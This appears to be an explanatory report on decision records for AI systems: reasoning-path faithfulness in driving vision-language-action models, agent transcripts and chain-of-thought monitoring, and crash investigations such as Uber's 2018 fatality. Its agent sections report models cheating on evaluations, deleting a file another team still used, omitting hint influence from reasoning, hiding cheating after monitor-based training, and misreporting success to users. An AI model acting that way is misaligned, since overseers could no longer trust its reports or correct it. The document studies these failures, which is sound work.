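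A probe is a small classifier that testers train on the network's internal numbers. They might collect the numbers in one layer for 10,000 video frames, half of them with a cyclist, and train the probe to identify which frames have one. If it is right 95% of the time on new frames, that layer contains information correlated with the presence of cyclists. However, if most of the cyclists were in cycle lanes, the probe may be detecting the lanes. Even if it detects cyclists, the later layers may not use that information. In 2020, Porter and colleagues described an early version of this approach as extremely laborious, with mixed success.

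Counterfactual inputs like the edited stop signs are harder to make for a whole traffic scene, because a removed car can leave a shadow or reflection that the network could use. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had five people rate three programs that erase objects from driving footage. The best averaged 4.6 out of 5, against 3.4 and 3.7 for the others, probably because it also erased shadows and glare. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as those where the glow of an erased car's tail lights remained on the road.

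Testers can change the numbers inside a network to check whether it uses what a probe has found. For example, they run the network on a frame with a cyclist and on the same frame without one. They then copy the numbers that seem to represent "cyclist" from the first run into the second and let the remaining layers finish. If the car now brakes even though the second frame has no cyclist, those numbers can cause braking. The main risk is creating a combination of numbers that never occurs in normal use, because the car's reaction to it may be a poor guide to normal driving.

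### When the object list disappears

End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a path for the car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that removing the hand-designed interfaces between perception, prediction and planning lets developers train the whole system together. But testers lose the list of detected objects that perception would otherwise pass to the later stages, so they can no longer easily tell whether the car missed a cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed. They also can't easily insert an artificial cyclist to test the planner.

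Neural networks also make automatic checks harder. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that safety rules refer to things like lanes, pedestrians and right of way. An end-to-end model has no entry for any of these, so a monitor has no equivalent of the cruise control's belief "safe" to check.

Developers have added readable outputs to some driving models. ORION, a research model, describes the scene, lists the important objects, recommends an action, and then produces a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence giving a manoeuvre and its cause, such as slowing down because the traffic light is red. Researchers call these vision-language-action models.

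An added output may not adequately replace the old object list, because the car may not use that output. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. One reason is that writing long explanations takes too long while driving.

Such a list can also be badly wrong. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in a simulator for Uber. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the text from one of them, ORION, mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time. In pedestrian scenarios, 60% to 72% of ORION's texts included things that were not there. A tester who treated this text as an object list would diagnose many perception failures that may have had no effect on the driving.

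### Do the stated reasons match the path?

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1. They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths. A third were unreliable, usually because they cited something the cameras didn't show, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lane were reliable in only 16 of 42.

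Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. For example, the text might describe a lane change while the path turned into the kerb. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although checking for mismatches would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths. These rates may not apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose scenes to cover many situations and one person did most of the labelling.

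Manalu and colleagues used a narrower test, checking whether the path ended on the side that the text named:

| Model and dataset | Paths that went the stated way |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

For the Alpamayo models, the text predicted the direction about as well as a coin toss would have, which looks much worse than the 74% agreement that Yu and colleagues found for Alpamayo 1.5. Bends in the road may partly explain the difference. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the path against the lanes on a map. When they gave this information to four automatic judges, all four became better at finding mismatches,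 though false alarms remained common. The Alpamayo results in the table should probably be read as a sign of trouble with small sideways movements, not as proof that half of all the reasons are false.

Developers can train a model to make its reasons and paths agree. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA first rewarded a small version of the model only for good reasoning. An AI grader's average score for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 62% to 53%. The explanations had become more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 85% without lowering the score.

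*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) checks more of the chain. It tests whether the scene description fits the image, whether the justification fits the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and whether the path fits both. After training for accurate paths alone, 43% of outputs on about 20,000 German driving scenes passed every check. Training that also rewarded consistency raised this to 61%. The AI model Gemini was used both to label the data for that reward and to score the results, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini labels outputs, although its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

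### Do the reasons influence the path?

A model's stated reason can match its path without having produced it, just as a passenger who says "we're slowing down for the lights" is usually right but doesn't control the brakes. To test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision, researchers replace the model's text, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes.

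ORION's text agreed with its acceleration or braking in at least 74% of cases at every distance in the scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues tried. But they also found that the text affected ORION's planned path regardless of its meaning. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The inserted text shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81% of steps and 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 metres.

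Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of text that researchers inserted. On the same empty road, a false report of a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.39 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the false report, the simulated car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text changed none of its planned distances, which rules out the insertion itself as the cause.

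This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on a simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. When the obstacle was a pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model wrote its own reasons. The car also crashed in three of four trials with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, but in none with a stopped car in the lane. Faithful reasons give testers information about the model's decisions, but they also mean that a mistaken reason can affect braking.

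Manalu and colleagues edited the reasons given by four models, subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, and compared each remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, reversing or replacing the stated decision moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, changes of meaning averaged about 3% of the camera-blanking effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots averaged about 16%. For these two models, having some text apparently matters much more than what the text says.

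Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and paths weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong for Alpamayo 1.5. Their results conflict less than their descriptions do, since both groups found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of the text and ORION barely does. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison for rewriting the text, because a driver should depend more on sight than on any one sentence. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2 metres, enough to determine whether a car hits a cyclist. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the text.

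Removing objects from the images gave a more encouraging result for the text. In the three models that Manalu and colleagues tested this way, the new explanations never mentioned the erased object. But the paths did not always match the new explanations. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its explanation from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. A tester who checked only whether the explanation responded to the scene would have passed the model.

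Earlier evidence suggests one reason why the text may not affect the path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of several driving models with different information missing. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed the planning scores, while leaving out the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them sharply. A version with no images and no reasoning matched or beat the full one. In much ordinary driving, the car continues as before, so a model can score well by extending its recent movement. The later editing experiments can show what a particular finished model does with its text, but this one can't because it compares models trained under different conditions.

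### The price of readable steps

Adding readable steps to a neural network doesn't necessarily make it perform worse, and in some current results it performs better. Porter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fully symbolic systems typically perform worse than neural networks on the specific tasks developers now give to AI. That may still be true of cars that run entirely on written rules.

*Alpamayo-R1* compares versions of the same small model with and without written reasons. On difficult scenes, the reasons reduced the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the model's six proposed paths from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time with reasons and 17% without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

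The clearest drawback of written reasons is the delay. Writing one of about 40 words or word fragments took 70 milliseconds and raised the total time per decision from 29 to 99 milliseconds. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels about one metre in the added 70 milliseconds. This is acceptable for most decisions, but a longer explanation would take proportionally longer, which creates pressure to keep the text short or leave it out.

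Written reasoning doesn't always improve a model's driving. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites two earlier driving models, including AutoVLA, whose developers found that reasoning in words made planning worse in some scenes. It proposes moving the intermediate reasoning into internal numbers, which might improve the driving but would remove the text that a tester can read. In *Alpamayo-R1*, short labels such as "slow down" slightly increased the path error in one comparison but reduced it by 5% in another that used a larger model.

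Training a model to give reasons consistent with its path may make the path slightly less accurate. In the experiment by Foutter and colleagues, the model trained for both accuracy and consistency had an average path error of 4.32 metres, about 4% more than the 4.17 metres of the model trained only for accuracy. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres when training rewarded both good reasoning and agreement between the reasoning and the path. But this compares the model before and after the extra training, so it doesn't show whether training for accuracy alone would have reduced the error more.

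Foutter and colleagues hoped that faithful reasons would help in rare emergencies. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes and counted how often a model recognised the hazard and responded because of it. Their model succeeded in only 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in only 4.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two of the 66 scenes.

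These performance gains don't show that the reasons are faithful. Training a network to write reasons could improve its internal processing even if the path it then plans doesn't depend on what it wrote. When Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after training that rewarded better driving, the paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. *RFEval* (2026) likewise finds that, for language models in general, accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

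The claim that readability reduces performance is therefore too broad. A short written reason can improve driving, though it adds some delay, and a modest loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a text that testers can check. These experiments do not show how much accuracy a car would lose if its planner had to work only from a readable object list, the option that would help testers most. Until someone measures that loss on current models, developers who remove the list to improve performance should have to show how much it improved.

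## Can a language-model agent's written reasoning serve as its decision record?

A language-model agent's written reasoning can serve only partly as its decision record. The agent works through a task by writing text, which includes reasoning and requests to use tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Its transcript is the full record of a run, with the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Software outside the model can log the tool calls and results, so the record of those can be complete. The reasoning is useful evidence about why the agent made those calls, but it often omits something that influenced the choice. In a 2025 experiment, when a hint had changed a model's answer, one model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and another only 39%.

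### What a transcript contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, the available tools and any other text the model receives before it starts. Execution is a loop, lasting from a few steps to thousands, in which the model writes some reasoning, requests a tool and reads the result. The outputs are the agent's final answer and the grade it received. Even the inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the test's designers, the software around the model and the model's provider may each add instructions.

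OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording software activity, has a format for linking these pieces. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span carries an identifier for the whole trace, one for itself and usually one for the parent span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each model call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend this to agents. The monitoring company Honeycomb lists the standard names, including "invoke_agent" for a run, "chat" for a model call and "execute_tool" for a tool call.

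Suppose an airline's agent may refund a ticket only within 24 hours of booking, or if the customer has insurance. A customer asks for a refund and adds that another employee has already promised one. A simplified trace of the run could look like this (the example is invented):

| Span | Parent | Operation | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_agent refunds | The whole run, 9.4 seconds |
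| 2 | 1 | chat | Input: refund policy and customer's message. Output: request to look up the booking |
| 3 | 1 | execute_tool get_booking | Result: booked 30 hours ago, no insurance, $420 |
| 4 | 1 | chat | Input: all of the above. Reasoning: "Booked yesterday, so within 24 hours." Output: request to refund $420 |
| 5 | 1 | execute_tool issue_refund | Result: $420 refunded |
| 6 | 1 | chat | Output: message confirming the refund |

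The database returned the right booking time and the payment system did what the agent asked, so the mistake is in span 4. A tester can rely on spans 3 and 5 even if the model misdescribed what it did, because the software that ran the tools wrote them. But the record of actions is complete only if it covers everything the agent can do. If an agent runs a script that changes a hundred files, the tool span may show only one command and a line of output, so testers also need logs from the computer that ran the script.

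The conventions make recording message text optional, partly because it may contain personal data. A valid trace can therefore show that span 4 took two seconds without showing what the model read or wrote. The format is also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive versions. One change redesigned how chat histories are recorded, because recording every message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. A military or commercial buyer who asks for "OpenTelemetry traces" should probably also specify the version and require the message text.

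### Why evaluators read transcripts as well as scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually report only whether the agent passed each one. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents cheated by finding the answers in online blogs, copying a later fix from a software project's history or altering the code that graded them. A grader that checks only the final result counts all of these as successes.

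How evaluators treat such runs can determine the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR obtained three estimates from the same runs:

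- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Without the transcripts, it might have published the last one, which is over 20 times the first.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in a shared store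 and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This completed the task, but no reasonable owner of the store would consider it a success. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

An agent can also fail because the test is broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests like the refund above while another model plays the customer. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's score is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

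Some of this increase was inevitable, because the search for faults started with tasks that almost every agent failed. The two averages imply a score of 1.6% on the faulty half. But Kirgis and colleagues then checked the flagged tasks by hand, and a separate group had already found many of the same faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but the transcripts showed that customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

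A shortcut that works can be a success in ordinary use, if the owner of the task is happy with the result. But people run benchmarks to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, and an agent's score provides little evidence about that if it found the answers online.

Another objection is that nobody can read millions of transcripts, so another language model usually has to, and it makes errors of its own. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a monitoring model catches 90% of the cheating but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 90 runs with cheating and 198 without, so more than two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the monitor's labels with human ones on transcripts that were not used to write its instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by building known shortcuts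 into tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This should give more reliable counts, but only of the shortcuts the designers included.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

According to the reasoning in the refund trace, the agent thought the customer was within the 24-hour limit. It may instead have given in to the claim about another employee's promise. Nobody can tell which from the trace, because the claim was in the model's input either way.

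A tester could find out by running span 4 another 100 times as it stands and 100 times without the claim. If the agent grants the refund in 90 of the runs with the claim and 10 of the runs without it, the claim has a large effect. If the reasoning rarely mentions the claim in those 90 runs, it is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. Testers have to compare many runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

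In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint switched a model to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

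They also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A tester who relied on that reasoning would almost never have discovered what the models had learned.

Researchers can find unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this by looking for contradictions between a model's answers. If a model answers yes to both "is river A longer than river B?" and "is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong, and something other than the stated reasoning may be driving the answers. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful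 than others, but not entirely faithful.

More recent models show the same gap in realistic tasks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents that had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within stated rules. Every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs, often without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the cheating action, because it controls how much it writes before each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

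When asked afterwards, models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. It could still detect many of the attempts because its monitor read the actions as well as the reasoning, and its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. Both methods can miss attempts, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

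An agent's written reasoning sometimes contains information that the agent leaves out of its report to the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user in its summary that the tests had been converted. A tester should therefore compare the actions, the reasoning and the final summary, and trust the actions where the three disagree.

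### When reasoning is good evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning might reveal what a model is doing. One is that a model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The much stronger reason is that some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

The second argument depends on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes text. For each word or word fragment, information passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something and reads it back. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the written text. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language.

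A model needs very little reasoning to copy an answer from a hint or give in to an insistent customer, so it has no need to write down the real cause. This may be why Chen and colleagues found so many omissions. A long plan to sabotage a software project would probably require much more writing, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might still write down only part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

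They also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect or predict behaviour from the reasoning. Reasoning can omit many causes of an agent's behaviour and still reveal that the agent is cheating. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which used 13 evaluations across 24 environments to measure monitorability. Some evaluations changed the input and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the model. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the method the model had used or a property of its work, such as cheating. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative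 cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors generally did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it needed more computing. Earlier in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar advantage to reading the reasoning. Their monitor caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating on coding tasks when it read the reasoning, and 60% when it read only the actions.

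These results are compatible with AISI's more pessimistic ones. OpenAI's researchers found that the reasoning adds a lot to what the actions show, while AISI found that the reasoning alone is not enough to detect cheating. Testers should therefore record both the actions and the reasoning, and treat missing reasoning as missing data, because an agent that wrote nothing suspicious may not have written down the relevant reasoning.

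*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that takes less effort. A language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on hard benchmarks, but high scores don't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. For example, "Booked yesterday, so within 24 hours" is easy to read and is enough to lead a person to the refund, even if the model actually granted it because of pressure from the customer. The paper presents the check as a way for developers to notice changes between models, for use alongside tougher tests.

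### How training can make reasoning less informative

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final result, reasoning affects the reward only by helping to produce that result. Reasoning that looks good earns nothing extra, so it can include an intention that the developers would dislike.

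Suppose a developer finds that a coding agent sometimes writes about cheating, and subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor sees this in the reasoning. The agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time and cheating always passes (these numbers are invented):

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
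| Cheats, and its reasoning mentions it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 |
| Cheats, and its reasoning doesn't mention it | 1 |

The developer wanted the second row, but the training favours the third. The penalty applies to the words, so it can remove them without removing the behaviour. The monitor would then report less cheating, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

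Baker and colleagues observed this when they added a monitor's judgment of the reasoning to the reward. The model cheated less at first, but with enough training it went back to cheating often, and the monitor could no longer detect this from its reasoning. The experiment with NVIDIA's driving model seems to be a milder example of the same problem, since rewarding good explanations made the explanations match the path less often.

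The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so training it to give answers people like may also make its reasoning more presentable. Rewards for shorter reasoning may cause a model to leave out important steps. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in internal numbers instead of text, as *LaST-VLA* proposes for driving. Testers would then depend more on techniques like internal probes.

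Training a model's written reasoning may still be justified in some cases. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of this training could make models considerably safer, which might justify a small loss of monitorability. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. This seems more sensible than a permanent ban, provided developers measure monitorability with a test they didn't use in training.

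METR credited OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning. The model was fairly open about cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean transcript is therefore ambiguous unless testers know how the developer trained the model. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, whereas AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to their reasoning. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

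### Finding the step that caused a failure

A failure can be hard to diagnose even from a complete transcript, because an agent may make several mistakes and recover from some of them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue properly from there would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. In the refund trace, the decisive mistake is at span 4, because reading "30 hours" correctly would have led to a refusal.

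The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore careful judgments, and to confirm one, a tester would have to correct the step and rerun the system, preferably several times.

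Language models were much worse at this than the experts. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, against about 12% for random guesses. The average hides a large difference between short and long logs. Systems that an algorithm had generated produced logs of at most 10 steps, while a hand-crafted system called Magentic-One produced logs of up to 130. *ReCast* (2026) reports more recent results for one of the original methods, in which a model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees:

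| Who chose the step | Correct on short logs | Correct on long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once (2025) | 13% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (2025) | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models, one step at a time (2026) | 30–32% | 17–21% |

The GPT-4o figures are averages across runs in which the model had the correct answer to the task and runs in which it didn't. Newer models are at least twice as accurate on long logs, but they still choose the wrong step about four times out of five.

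Counting near misses as correct makes results look better than they are. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three models found the exact step in 22% to 27% of all Who&When failures and came within three steps in about 60%. But about two-thirds of those failures have logs of 10 steps or fewer, and a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) accepts the right step or any of the three before it. By this standard, seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded on 54% to 74% of the short logs but 21% to 33% of the long ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, they scored 13% to 26%.

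*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that if decisive mistakes tend to occur at certain positions in a log, a method can score well by guessing those positions without analyzing the run. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on such guessing, which should be standard practice.

TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Patronus AI, tests whether a model can find all the errors in an agent's run, rather than a single cause of failure. People annotated the errors in 148 long traces from research and coding agents. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL's strictest measure counts a reported error only if both its location and its category match the human label, so part of the low score may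 reflect disagreements over how to classify errors that the model did find.

*CodeTracer* (2026) arranges the record of a coding run into a tree, and models that searched the tree located the relevant steps considerably better than models given the raw log. Even with the tree, at most 45% of the steps flagged by any of three models were relevant, and the most thorough model found only 55% of the relevant steps. An engineer could use the flagged steps to decide where to start reading, but would be unwise to base repairs on them.

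The methods are more useful for groups of failures than for single ones. In the hand-crafted system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive mistakes most often. A developer with a hundred failed runs could reasonably work on that agent first. More complete records might improve the diagnosis of single runs. Many attribution datasets contain only partial traces, and *Structural Baselines Matter* cites evidence that access to the full run can change how well a method performs.

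## What have decision records shown after real failures?

In four well-documented failures, decision records explained behaviour that nobody could have explained by watching the system. One record showed that an Uber test car had been tracking a pedestrian for more than five seconds before it killed her. The records were less useful for deciding who was to blame or whether a language model's stated reasons were its real ones. In three of the four cases, the people who needed the information got it late or incomplete.

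### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In the dashcam video, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before the impact, so a viewer could easily conclude that the car had almost no warning.

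The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found that the street was much easier to see at night than the video suggests. The car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away. Uber gave the investigators the software's log, which is condensed here:

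| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Continues |
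| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The predicted paths were wrong largely because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and a single position does not show which way something is moving. After each change, the software therefore treated Herzberg as stationary or predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

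The last second was also lost to a delay that Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. If the collision was unavoidable after the delay, the car would slow only gradually, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

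The bad predictions probably mattered more than the delay. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, instead of 39, if it had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first labelled her a bicycle, it could have stopped several metres short of her.

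Other evidence would have missed most of this. The software reported no sensor or system failures, so a simple fault log would have been empty. Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. A crash recorder that followed the Transport Research Laboratory's short list of recommended data would have kept the changing labels but not the predicted paths, which show the effect of the discarded history.

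The log does not show why the classifier's output kept changing. Investigators also had to rely on Uber for the labels and predicted paths, although they could check the car's speed and movements against separate data from Volvo's control units. A log of the car's decisions could not explain the operator's behaviour, so the NTSB used footage from a camera facing into the car, which showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

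Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. It also stopped switching off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo had simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle pedestrians who behave differently.

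### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise then hit her too. The taxi stopped, then moved again with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. A bystander could see the taxi stop and move again, but could not tell whether it had detected the collision.

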